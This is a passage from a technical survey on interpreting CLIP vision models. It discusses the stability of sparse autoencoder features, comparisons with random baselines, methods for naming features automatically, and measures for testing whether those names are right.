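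That comparison gives Sparse CLIP an advantage, though. Based on the published totals, an average active feature fires on about 4% of images in the Prisma SAE but 0.7% in Sparse CLIP, and a smaller set of images is likely to be more uniform. The underlying CLIP models also differ in size. Sparse CLIP doesn't help with auditing existing models, but its features are clearly part of the model, because they are the coordinates it uses to compare images and text.

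### Would another training run find the same features?

One way to test whether an SAE's features belong to the CLIP model it was trained on is to retrain the SAE from a different random starting point. Concepts that CLIP represents clearly should appear both times. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) ran this test on CLIP and three similar models in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features on the final embeddings of both images and texts. They then paired the features of two runs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity between paired directions, and called this average the stability.

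It was 0.16 over all features but 0.92 among the 512 features with the highest average activation. These 512 features, out of 4,096, account for 99% of the total activation.

The rare features are even less stable than the features overall, whose average cosine is 0.16. The 512 common features contribute $0.92\times512/4096\approx0.115$ to that average, so the rare ones have an average cosine of about 0.05. The typical rare feature therefore has practically no counterpart in the other run.

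Changing the mixture of images and texts in the training data had a similar effect. More text produced more features for text, but the most active features stayed much the same. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from rare features and that the core features are reliable. This helps anyone who wants a summary of CLIP's main concepts, but it is more worrying for an auditor, because an unexpected association, such as one between a nationality and weapons, would probably be rare in the data. One SAE might have a feature for it and another might not.

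Their results also show how the sparsity rule shapes activations. Most features in their SAEs fire almost exclusively for images or almost exclusively for texts, yet many of these features' directions are nearly perpendicular to whatever separates images from texts. Texts may have slightly higher dot products with such a direction than images do. If the cut-off for being among the most active features falls between the two, only texts activate the feature, and every image gets a zero, including those just below the cut-off.

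An unstable feature can still be meaningful. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared SAEs across many seeds, layers and dictionary sizes. The unstable features had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface forms, but together they covered low-dimensional regions that reappeared between runs. Suppose a concept occupies a plane. One SAE might describe the plane with directions at 0° and 90°, and another with directions at 45° and 135°. The closest match between their directions would have a cosine of only 0.71, even though both SAEs had found the same plane.

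As a precaution, an auditor can train several SAEs and record how often each feature has a close match in the others. A feature that recurs is probably not an accident of one training run. A feature that appears in only one SAE is worth checking with other methods before the auditor reports or dismisses it.

### Do trained SAEs beat random ones?

Even a stable feature could reflect the method more than the model, because any two runs use the same method. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared trained SAEs with partly random SAEs. In all its comparisons on real models, the model under study was fully trained, and only the SAE's weights were random.

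The first experiment used artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, SAEs explained 71% of the variance. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, Top-K, recovered 43%.

The main experiments used language models. The table gives results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. "Single-feature accuracy" is how often the best single feature correctly predicts a concept, such as a text's topic. Guessing would give 50%.

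| SAE | Encoder (decides what activates a feature) | Decoder (the feature's direction) | Variance explained | Single-feature accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Learned | Learned | 85% | 72% |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Learned | Learned, but with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a random start | 79% | 66% |
| Frozen decoder | Learned | Random | 43% | 67% |
| Frozen encoder | Random, with learned thresholds | Learned | 48% | 64% |

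The soft-frozen SAE scored almost as well as the fully trained one (0.88 versus 0.90) on a test in which a language model described each feature and then used the description to predict what would activate it. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

That conclusion is fair, but the soft-frozen SAE is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ in any perpendicular direction learned during training. That is large in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02. The encoder matters more for activation intervals because it determines which inputs activate a feature, and in this version it was fully trainable. The version with a frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant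 comparison, and only about 30% of its features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Some random features look meaningful, but on this evidence most don't look as meaningful as trained ones.

In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues applied the idea to CLIP with a simpler comparison. They compared Prisma's trained SAEs for four layers of ViT-B/32 with SAEs of the same design that had random, untrained encoder and decoder weights. Both sets of SAEs used the same trained CLIP model. They picked features with an activation frequency below 0.1% and displayed the images at the 100th, 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of each feature's activation. This is one of the few published comparisons of CLIP features to include images below the top-activating ones.

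Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones. Many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the researchers said the difference was not always sharp. They judged the images by eye and gave no scores, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

It isn't surprising that random features can look coherent, because neighbours in CLIP's activation space tend to be similar images, just as neighbours in BERT's tend to be similar sentences. The comparison also used rare features, which probably made the result closer. In Prisma's SAEs for all tokens, an average feature is active on between 1% and 4% of tokens, so features active less than 0.1% of the time are unusual. The retraining experiments suggest that the rarest features are the least reliable.

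There is better evidence from vision models that training an SAE helps. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares trained SAEs with SAEs whose decoders are random, on the vision encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. The trained SAEs reconstructed activations better in every setting and used fewer features. In one layer of DINOv2, the random-decoder SAEs needed 1,177 active features per token and still left 18.5% of the variance unexplained. The better fit doesn't show that each learned direction is a concept.

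For CLIP, a more informative test would mix trained and random features, sample images from every activation interval, and have people label the images without knowing whether each came from a trained or random feature. If the concept share rises as steeply for random features as for trained ones, the trained SAE adds little beyond the similarity between images that CLIP already provides.

### Local and image-wide features

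Suppose that a feature is real and stable, and that its images at every activation level show dogs. It might respond to a patch of fur or to the fact that there is a dog somewhere in the image. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, call this difference *information scope* and measure it with a Contextual Dependency Score. For each feature, they do the following:

1. Take the five images that activate the feature most.
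2. Enlarge each image slightly and cut out two crops, one shifted by a single patch across and down.
3. Run both crops through CLIP and record the feature's activation on every patch in the region they share. The pixels in these patches are identical, but their positions and some of their surroundings differ.
4. Scale each map of activations to add up to 1 and compute how far one would have to move the activation, on average, to turn the first map into the second.
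5. Divide this distance by the diagonal of the shared region and average over the five images.

When the crop shifts, a detector for fur should stay on the fur and score near zero, while a feature that carries information about the whole image may jump to a different patch. In ViT-B/16, Ro and colleagues put the boundary between local and image-wide features at a score of 0.14, or a movement of about 2.6 patches. By their boundaries, 29% of features were image-wide in ViT-B/16, 15% in ViT-L/14 and 32% in a higher-resolution version of ViT-L/14.

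The image-wide features respond mostly to *outlier tokens*, which are patch tokens with unusually large activation vectors. These tokens tend to appear in plain areas such as the sky. Earlier work found that they lose most of the detail of their own patch and store information about the whole image. In ViT-B/16, the average activation of the image-wide group was 83 on outlier tokens and 1.7 on others. The local group averaged 10 on outlier tokens and 32 on others.

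Showing a labeller only the patch with the highest activation is especially misleading when the feature is image-wide. The labeller needs to see the whole image, and it may be better to record the feature at the class token than to take its maximum over patches. For a local feature, the labeller needs to see the patch, because they may pick the wrong object from the whole image.

Ro and colleagues also removed the local features and the image-wide features separately from the patch tokens and trained simple classifiers on what remained. For ViT-B/16, removing the local features reduced ImageNet accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9% and the score for marking out objects from 25.9 to 11.7. Removing the image-wide features slightly improved both. This fits the idea that local features carry spatial detail, but the local group is also more than twice as large. In the higher-resolution ViT-L/14, removing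 either group improved ImageNet accuracy, so the experiment doesn't clearly separate useful features from useless ones.

The score uses only five images from the top of each feature's range. A feature could respond to fur at high activations and to the general setting at low ones, and still be scored as local. Computing the score separately for each activation interval would be an easy extension.

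### Concepts with more than one dimension

An interval plot assumes that a concept varies along one scale, from absent to strong. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Structuring Sparsity*, arguing that a concept such as an arch or a face often occupies a region with several dimensions, which an SAE breaks up into separate directions.

Their alternative, the *block-sparse featurizer*, groups directions into blocks and represents an activation vector as a sum of a few blocks:

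$$x\approx\sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g$$

$D_g$ contains the directions in block $g$, $z_g$ is a short list of coordinates within the block, and $S$ is the small set of active blocks. The simplest version keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest length $\lVert z_g\rVert$ and sets the others to zero. It has no ReLU, so the coordinates can be negative. A block's length measures how strongly its concept is present, and its coordinates indicate which variety of the concept it is.

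In tests on artificial data made of curved shapes, these featurizers recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, while a Top-K SAE recovered about 53%. The researchers built the data to match their method's assumptions, so the result shows what an SAE would miss if those assumptions held for a real model.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude from 32,000 concepts in the vision model DINOv3 that most visual concepts have two to four dimensions. They measured how many dimensions each block effectively uses with the stable rank. If the squared sizes of a block's contributions along its main axes are $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$, the stable rank is $(s_1+s_2+\dots)/s_1$. It is 1 if everything lies on a line and 2 if the squared sizes are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Blocks with 16 directions rarely had a stable rank above 4. One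 block covered arches, and different parts of it responded to the bottom and the top of the arch.

They don't consider this a final answer. Nothing restricts a featurizer to one direction when it can use 16, and a block could combine two concepts that often occur together. But the method did offer a new explanation of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the first neurons studied with activation intervals. According to the new analysis, these neurons all read from a single continuous region in which position corresponds to the angle of the curve.

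If a concept has this shape, a single activation value is ambiguous. Suppose a feature responds most to curves at 0° and its activation is $r\cos\theta$, where $r$ is how clear the curve is and $\theta$ is its angle on the circle that encodes orientation. A faint curve at 0° with $r=0.5$ and a clear one at 60° with $r=1$ both give 0.5. The middle interval would then mix faint curves at one angle with clear curves at another, much like the snow and dogs of neuron 136. The ReLU would also set the activation to zero for every curve beyond 90°.

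None of these results comes from CLIP. DINOv3 learns from images alone, and a model trained on captions might represent fewer gradual variations, since captions seldom mention them. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), a follow-up that guides the blocks with object outlines, also uses DINOv3.

One could adapt activation intervals to blocks by sampling images according to both the length $\lVert z_g\rVert$ and the position within the block, but the number of labels needed grows quickly with the block's dimension. Five intervals per dimension make 25 cells in two dimensions and 625 in four. At 100 images per cell, a single four-dimensional concept would need 62,500 labels.

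## How are unlabelled features given names?

A *label* is a short verbal description of what a unit responds to, such as "snow" or "written numbers". People can write labels by hand after looking at a unit's images, but Prisma's sparse autoencoders for the 12 layers of ViT-B/32 have about 590,000 features. Labelling them at a minute each would take one person almost five years of full-time work, so researchers have tried to automate it. Some methods match each unit to words in CLIP's shared space, while others have a vision-language model (a chatbot that accepts pictures) describe the unit's images. A method from 2026 works from CLIP's weights and needs no images.

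### Matching neurons to words

*CLIP-Dissect* introduced an early matching method in 2022. It can name the neurons of any vision network, not only CLIP's:

1. Run a probing dataset and a list of candidate words through CLIP, and compute the similarity of every image to every word.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record each neuron's activation, averaged over positions.
3. For each neuron, choose the word whose similarities best match the neuron's activations.

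The result depends heavily on how one scores the match in step 3. On the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, cosine similarity chose the right class name for only 16%, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. The best score was right for 95%. It is a refinement of

$$\mathrm{score}(t)=\log p(t\mid B)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

$B$ is the set of images that activate the neuron most, and $p(t\mid B)$ is the probability, according to CLIP, that word $t$ fits all of them. The second term penalises words that also fit the top images of other neurons in the layer. With a single image and $\lambda=1$, words are ranked by how many times likelier they are than usual. If "dog" has a probability of 30% for this neuron and 10% on average, it is three times as likely as usual. If "dalmatian" has 20% and 0.2%, it is 100 times as likely, so it ranks higher despite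 its lower probability. The refined version uses only the top 100 images, with slightly less weight on each successive one.

The 95% is a best case, since the class names were the only candidate labels. The average similarity in meaning between label and class name was 0.97 with those candidates, 0.53 with 20,000 common English words, and 0.42 with 3,000 words.

The method can name things that are missing from the probing dataset. With a dataset that contained no dogs, it gave the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons, and it correctly labelled a little blue heron neuron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. These labels come from CLIP's associations, which someone looking at the images may be unable to check.

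If CLIP is used to label its own units, the labelling has the same weaknesses as the network under study. CLIP responds to written words as well as to objects, so it may give the label "pizza" both to a unit that responds to pizzas and to one that responds only to the written word. An auditor needs to tell these units apart to find out whether a sign can fool the model.

### TEXTSPAN and attention heads

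An attention head adds a whole vector to the residual stream, so a single word is unlikely to describe it. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues introduced TEXTSPAN, an algorithm that looks for a set of texts $\mathcal T$ that explains as much as possible of the variation in a head's output over $K$ images:

$$V(\mathcal T)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}(c_k-\bar c)\right\rVert^2$$

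Here $c_k$ is the head's contribution to the embedding of image $k$, $\bar c$ is the average contribution, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}$ keeps only the part that the chosen texts can express. Trying every possible set would take too long, so TEXTSPAN is greedy:

1. Compute the dot product of every candidate text with the head's output for every image.
2. Choose the text whose dot products vary most.
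3. Remove that text's direction from the head's outputs and from all remaining texts.
4. Repeat until there are enough texts.

Step 3 prevents the list from filling up with near-synonyms. Suppose a head's output has a variance of 4 along "triangle" and 1 along "oval", which is at right angles to it. "Pyramid" lies between them and has a cosine of 0.9 with "triangle". At first, its dot products with the output have a variance of $0.81\times4+0.19\times1=3.43$, far above that of "oval". Once the algorithm has removed "triangle", the variance for "pyramid" falls to 0.19, so the algorithm picks "oval" next.

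For one head in ViT-L/14, the first texts were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", so Gandelsman and colleagues named it "Shapes". Other heads specialised in colours, counting or places. Many had no clear role. The researchers suggest that these heads may have no coherent property, that the candidate list may lack the right texts, or that some heads make sense only in combination.

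They then kept only the part of each head's output in the last four layers that 60 texts could express, and replaced the output of the rest of the model with its average. ImageNet accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model. This is weaker evidence for the labels than it seems, because each head in this model can write in only 64 independent directions, and 60 texts cover nearly all of them. Better evidence is that the texts outperformed random vectors and common English words for every number of texts tested.

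The candidates were 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT-3.5. After seeing early patterns, the researchers asked it for more sentences of the same kinds, such as descriptions of colours. That makes a colour head easier to recognise, but it also makes an ambiguous head more likely to look like one. Someone still has to read the texts and decide what they have in common. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) gave this step to ChatGPT, with five hand-labelled heads as examples.

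### Words for sparse features

An SAE trained on CLIP's final embeddings makes naming simpler, because each feature's direction $d_j$ lies in the same space as text. The label can be the word with the most similar direction:

$$\mathrm{label}_j=\arg\max_t\,\cos\big(d_j,\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\big)$$

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) explains that DiscoverThenName, a method from 2024, names each feature after the word with the highest cosine similarity to the feature's direction. For example, if "snow" has a cosine of 0.35 and every other word has a lower one, the feature is named "snow".

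Qin and colleagues use words as inputs instead. Their Sparse CLIP has sparse features built in and uses the same features for images and texts, so they ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and listed the ones that activated each feature most. They took the first word of every synonym set in WordNet, a dictionary database, and added 20,000 common English words. For most features, the listed words fitted the top-activating images well. A "dog" feature, for example, responded to photographs of dogs, dog logos and the written word "dog".

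The top words matched the images less closely for a feature named "British". Its images included money, buildings and food, but its top words were mostly names of cities. Someone who saw only the words might have thought the feature was about cities.

### A nearest word always exists

All of these methods can assign only names that are in their vocabulary. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, describe images as weighted sums of 15,000 words and two-word phrases that are common in web captions. The list lacked many animal species, such as "red-breasted merganser", and adding ImageNet's class names improved classification significantly. Associations that no short phrase describes are even harder to name, and they may be among those an auditor most needs to find.

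A larger vocabulary doesn't help if the unit has no single direction. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* describes neurons using a vocabulary of 30,000 words. One neuron's top images showed routers, but its description included "kobe" and "redmond". The vocabulary contained "routers", and that word ranked clearly first when the researchers examined the neuron's contribution through a single attention head. The same step brought little improvement for a neuron whose images showed people, replacing "smileys" and "masterpieces" with "cnn" and "cto".

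Comparing directions also requires the unit to be in the space that CLIP shares with text, and training guarantees this only for the final embedding. In a 12-layer vision transformer, directions seem to start to align with text only around layer 9. Gandelsman and colleagues applied TEXTSPAN only to the last four layers. CLIP-Dissect also works in early layers because it compares patterns of response over images instead of directions.

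Even in the final space, image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, a separation called the *modality gap*. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image embedding from images and the average word embedding from words before comparing them. Without this step, their descriptions got worse on every measure they tested.

Even a meaningless direction has a nearest word. In ViT-B/32's 512-dimensional embedding, a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.18 with the nearest of 20,000 words if the words pointed in unrelated directions. The directions of real words are related, so it would be better to measure this baseline by running the same search on random directions.

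Good performance does not show that the words are right. Bhalla and colleagues found that random directions often reconstructed CLIP's embeddings about as accurately as real words did, measured by cosine similarity. But real words were much better for zero-shot classification, which suggests that they capture the part of the embedding that carries meaning.

Tapli and colleagues give a more extreme example. They studied *concept bottleneck models*, classifiers that score an image on a list of concepts and then predict its class from those scores. With random strings of letters as the concepts, such a model still reached more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. Terms from Roman law worked as well. If $f(x)$ is the image's embedding, $W_c$ turns it into concept scores and $W_f$ turns those scores into classes, then

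$$W_fW_cf(x)=Wf(x)$$

The two steps amount to one matrix $W$, so training can find a good classifier whatever the concepts are called. To show that the names matter, a researcher has to replace them with irrelevant ones and check that the results get worse.

### Features that respond only to images

Running words through an SAE, as Qin and colleagues did with Sparse CLIP, often fails for ordinary CLIP models, because most SAE features respond almost only to images or almost only to texts. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured how far each feature favours images:

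$$\mathrm{modality}_i=\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb E_{\text{images}}[z_i]+\mathbb E_{\text{texts}}[z_i]}$$

If the feature's activation $z_i$ averages 0.30 on images and 0.01 on texts, the score is 0.97. Most words, including the right name, will leave such a feature at zero. The same measure showed that most of Sparse CLIP's features respond to both images and texts.

The nearest-word method may still work, because many of the single-modality features have directions that barely distinguish images from texts. Another option is to find a text feature that represents the same thing. Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced the *Bridge score* to measure such links between an image feature $i$ and a text feature $j$:

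$$B_{ij}=\mathbb E\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The average is taken over images paired with their own captions. The score is high only if the two features are active on matching pairs and point in similar directions. Suppose an image feature for snow has an average product of 0.5 with a text feature for winter, and their directions have a cosine of 0.4. Their score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A text feature that is active for almost every caption might have an average product of 2, but with a cosine of 0.02 its score would be only 2 × 0.02 = 0.04.

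The researchers used the score to study how CLIP connects images with texts, but an auditor could also use it to name features. The texts that activate feature $j$ would suggest a name for feature $i$. One image feature often links to several text features, so the auditor would often get several candidate names. The method would work worst for things that captions leave out, such as watermarks and backgrounds, and many shortcuts are of this kind.

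### Captioning a unit's images

Captioning does not need a fixed vocabulary. A researcher gives a vision-language model a grid of images that activate a unit and asks what the images have in common. The method works in any layer, and the answer can be a phrase like "cat in a cardboard box". However, many vision-language models process images with a CLIP-style encoder, so they may miss some of the same things CLIP misses.

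MILAN (2022) trained a model on people's descriptions of neurons. *CLIP-Dissect* reports that MILAN's labels were sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong. General-purpose chatbots later replaced such specialised models. In 2024, researchers showed GPT-4 pictures of frogs with heatmaps that marked the surrounding leaves as the cause of the activation, but it kept naming the frogs. When the researchers masked the frogs, GPT-4 often had too little context to interpret what remained.

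The grid may be ambiguous. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a feature active on pictures of dogs could represent dogs, one breed or something the dogs are doing. They also give a reason to distrust heatmaps for CLIP. They passed image patches from several encoders to a language model and recorded which patches most activated features with known meanings, such as "cat". With the language model Gemma-2-2B, the patch was on the right object 93% of the time for the encoder DINOv2 but only 20% for CLIP. The features belonged to the language model, and CLIP did better with other language models, so the 20% doesn't apply directly to CLIP's own features. But it fits the finding that some of CLIP's patches carry information about the whole image.

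### How a label from the top interval can mislead

Captioning usually starts from the top-activating images. One way to improve it is to caption images from several activation intervals separately. Here is an invented feature that shows why this matters, with activations recorded on a million images:

| Activation | Images | Stethoscope | Hospital room or uniform | Woman in plain blue clothes, no medical setting |
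|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 95% | 90% | 0% |
| Medium | 9,900 | 8% | 70% | 5% |
| Weak | 90,000 | 0.2% | 6% | 30% |
| Zero | 900,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% |

Any method that uses the top 100 images will label this feature "stethoscope". That label fits the strong interval, but only about 1,070 of the 100,000 images that activate the feature show a stethoscope. In the medium interval, "hospital" would be a much better name. In the weak interval, women in blue clothes are 15 times as common as among images with zero activation, so the model may associate them with medical work. An auditor would want to report this finding, but the label "stethoscope" would hide it.

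Captioning by interval might also miss it. In a grid of nine images from the weak interval, two or fewer would show such a woman 46% of the time, and the vision-language model could easily describe the grid as "various people and objects". A more reliable method would be to caption 100 images from each interval individually, count how often each concept appears, and compare the counts with those for images at zero. However, even one request per interval would add up to about 2.9 million requests for five intervals of every Prisma feature in ViT-B/32.

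### Adding images that do not activate the unit

A unit that responds to cardboard boxes may get the label "cat" if the images that activate it often show cats sitting in boxes. To address this, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, take the images that activate the unit most and pair each with the most similar image, according to CLIP, that activates the unit less than average. A vision-language model is then given both sets and describes what is present only in the first.

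With this contrast, the model wrote 529 different labels for 200 SAE features of CLIP, at three labels per feature, compared with 390 without it. The labels for one feature changed from general human activities to women, because the contrasting images mainly showed men. The top images for another feature mostly showed Asian men in business clothes, and the new labels emphasised their Asian origin. An auditor would want to know about features like these, although any origin a model infers from a photograph needs checking.

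The researchers also use the contrasting images to choose between candidate labels. If $\phi^+$ is the embedding of an activating image and $\phi^-$ that of its partner, both of length 1, they compute

$$v=\phi^+-\gamma\,\langle\phi^+,\phi^-\rangle\,\phi^-$$

They add up these vectors over all pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and choose the label closest to the total. Suppose the activating image is 0.6 "box" plus 0.8 "cat", where the two directions are perpendicular, and its partner is pure "cat". Before the subtraction, "cat" is the better match. With $\gamma=0.5$, 0.6 "box" and 0.4 "cat" remain, and with $\gamma=1$, only "box" remains.

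One feature's top images nearly all showed spiders, and older methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The contrasting images contained spiders and insects but no webs, so the new method labelled it "spider web", which activated the feature much more strongly. But subtracting too much of the contrast can remove part of the correct concept. When the contrasting images for an elephant feature showed other animals from the same habitat, the label became "elephant tree", a plant. Reducing $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.5 changed it to "African elephant".

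The overall gains over CLIP-Dissect were moderate. When Bouanani and colleagues generated images from the labels, features of a Top-K SAE reached on average 57% of their maximum activation with the chosen labels and 53% with CLIP-Dissect's. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, the figures were 35% and 33%. They tested only the 200 features with the highest average activation in each SAE, so rare features may behave differently.

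Contrastive labelling uses more of the activation range than captioning top images does, but it still skips the middle. In the stethoscope example, it would compare the images with the strongest activations with below-average ones, and the hospital images in the medium interval would probably appear in neither set. In the researchers' test of how well a label predicts activations over the whole range, Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums of concepts did better, with an average correlation of 0.28 against 0.24.

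### Naming from the weights alone

Every method that looks at a unit's images depends on the probing dataset. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, avoid this by naming parts of attention heads without running any images through the model. A head multiplies what it reads from each token by a fixed matrix $W_{VO}$ before adding it to the residual stream. *Singular value decomposition* splits this matrix into simple parts:

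$$W_{VO}=U\Sigma V^{\top}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

In each part, $u_i$ is a direction the head reads, $v_i$ is the direction it writes in response, and $\sigma_i$ is how strongly it writes. Each head in ViT-L/14 has 64 such parts. Gentile and colleagues map each $v_i$ into CLIP's shared space and describe it as a weighted sum of a few phrases.

The single nearest phrase would often be an incomplete name. If a direction means "red apple" but the vocabulary has only "red" and "apple", picking one loses half the meaning. The method picks one phrase, then looks for another to fit the part of the direction that is still unexplained. It scores phrases higher if they resemble the ones already chosen. One direction got "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which together clearly suggest pairs, though none is a good name by itself.

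Preferring similar phrases makes the descriptions easier to read, but it could make a direction look more uniform than it is. If a direction combined winter scenes with the colour red, the method would tend to keep adding winter phrases once it had chosen one. Even 50 phrases did not fully reconstruct every direction. Gentile and colleagues suggest that the remainder is noise without a human meaning, and replacing the directions in the last layer with their reconstructions hardly affected classification. But an association that nobody has a phrase for would also be in the remainder, and ordinary classification tests could easily miss it.

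Working from weights avoids the bias of a probing dataset, but it provides no activations. The names describe what a head can write, not which images make it do so or how strongly. The sign of a direction is also arbitrary, because reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged. A head that writes "winter" for some images writes the negative of that direction for images that point the other way along $u_i$. The method describes a direction only by adding phrases, so it leaves the negative side unnamed.

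## How can a feature's name be tested?

A feature's name can fail in two ways. The images that activate the feature may have so little in common that no short name would fit them. Or the images may look alike, but the name may describe the wrong thing about them, as "dog" would for a feature that responds to the snow in photographs of huskies. Comparing the images can reveal the first problem. Finding the second requires using the name to predict the feature's activations on new images.

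### Do the images resemble one another?

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the *MonoSemanticity score*, which measures how alike a unit's images are without using a label. They rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Then they average the similarity of all pairs of images, giving each pair a weight equal to the product of its two rescaled activations $\tilde a$:

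$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

A pair with activations of 1 and 0.5 therefore counts 50 times as much as a pair with 0.1 and 0.1. The similarity $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of the two images' embeddings in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. Using CLIP here would be partly circular, because if CLIP gave two unrelated things similar embeddings, a feature that mixed them would look monosemantic.

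The researchers checked the score by asking 71 people which of two sets of images was more focused on a single concept. The majority agreed with the score in 83% of 1,000 questions. Agreement was 57% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by 0.8 or more.

In a CLIP ViT-L/14, the highest-scoring neuron in each of five layers scored 0.01. The highest-scoring features of SAEs with the same number of units scored between 0.57 and 0.86, and about 90% of the features in one such SAE scored higher than the neurons.

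This comparison is unfair to neurons, because the rescaling gives weight to images that do not activate them. Suppose a neuron detects one ImageNet class perfectly. Its activation is 10 on that class, which makes up 0.1% of the images, and varies between −4 and 4 on everything else. After rescaling, the class has an activation of about 1 and a typical other image has 0.29. Pairs of images from the class carry about 0.001% of the total weight, so the neuron would score about the same as one with random activations. An SAE feature that detects the class equally well but is exactly zero on all other images would score the full similarity between images in the class.

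The published figures fit this explanation. The best neuron scored 0.01 in every layer of CLIP and in three other encoders. The first version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measured similarity with a CLIP model, and there the best neurons all scored 0.50 and the worst 0.47. Both 0.01 and 0.5 are probably the average similarity of two random ImageNet photographs according to the encoder used to measure it.

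Comparisons between SAEs don't have this problem, but the highest scores can still be misleading. They rose to 1.00 in SAEs with 64 features per coordinate. Such an SAE has about 65,000 features, and about 20 are active on each image, so the average feature is active on only about 15 of the 50,000 test images. With so few images, a perfect score may come from a couple of near-duplicate pictures. Over all features, scores improved up to four features per coordinate and then declined.

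### Which intervals decide the score?

Although strong activations get more weight, there are usually far fewer of them. The invented stethoscope feature from the discussion of labels shows the effect. Its strongest images showed stethoscopes, its medium ones mostly hospitals, and many of its weak ones women in plain blue clothes. Suppose that its average activations, as a fraction of the maximum, are as follows:

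| Interval | Images | Average activation | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 0.8 | 1% |
| Medium | 9,900 | 0.3 | 39% |
| Weak | 90,000 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Zero | 900,000 | 0 | 0% |

If an interval has a share $w$ of the total activation, pairs within it carry about $w^2$ of the weight. Pairs of weak images carry 36%, pairs of one weak and one medium image 47%, and pairs of medium images 15%. Pairs that include a strong image carry only 2%. The feature would get a low score even if its top 100 images were nearly identical.

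The score usefully covers the weak range, but a single number can't show where the images stop resembling one another. Computing the score within each interval and between each pair of intervals would show this without extra labelling.

### Can people predict which image activates a unit more?

If a unit's images have something in common, people who have seen some of them should be able to predict its response to others. In the human tests described earlier, Zimmermann and colleagues found that people could do this well only at the extremes of a unit's activation range. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 judged each of the 767 units. Two of the nine models were versions of CLIP, and training on 400 million images instead of one million did not make their units easier to predict.

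Such studies are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a measure of image similarity. For a test image $q$, let $\Delta(q)$ be its average similarity to the unit's top-activating images minus its average similarity to the least activating ones. The estimated probability of choosing correctly between a strongly activating image $q^+$ and a weakly activating one $q^-$ is

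$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability rises. Averaged over 20 pairs, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. The researchers estimate that noise in the human answers would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. An untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour, so people can predict the responses of a unit that has learned nothing. In an exploratory comparison, two kinds of SAE were not systematically better than the original layers. Pach and colleagues had found a large advantage for SAEs, but their rescaling favoured features with activations of exactly zero. The automated test's main results use only images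 with extreme activations, so they would miss an advantage that SAEs had at less extreme activations.

### Using a label to predict activations

*Simulation* tests a label by having a person or model use it to predict the unit's activation on new images, then comparing the predictions with the true values. The method comes from research on language models, and Oikarinen and Weng adapted it to images.

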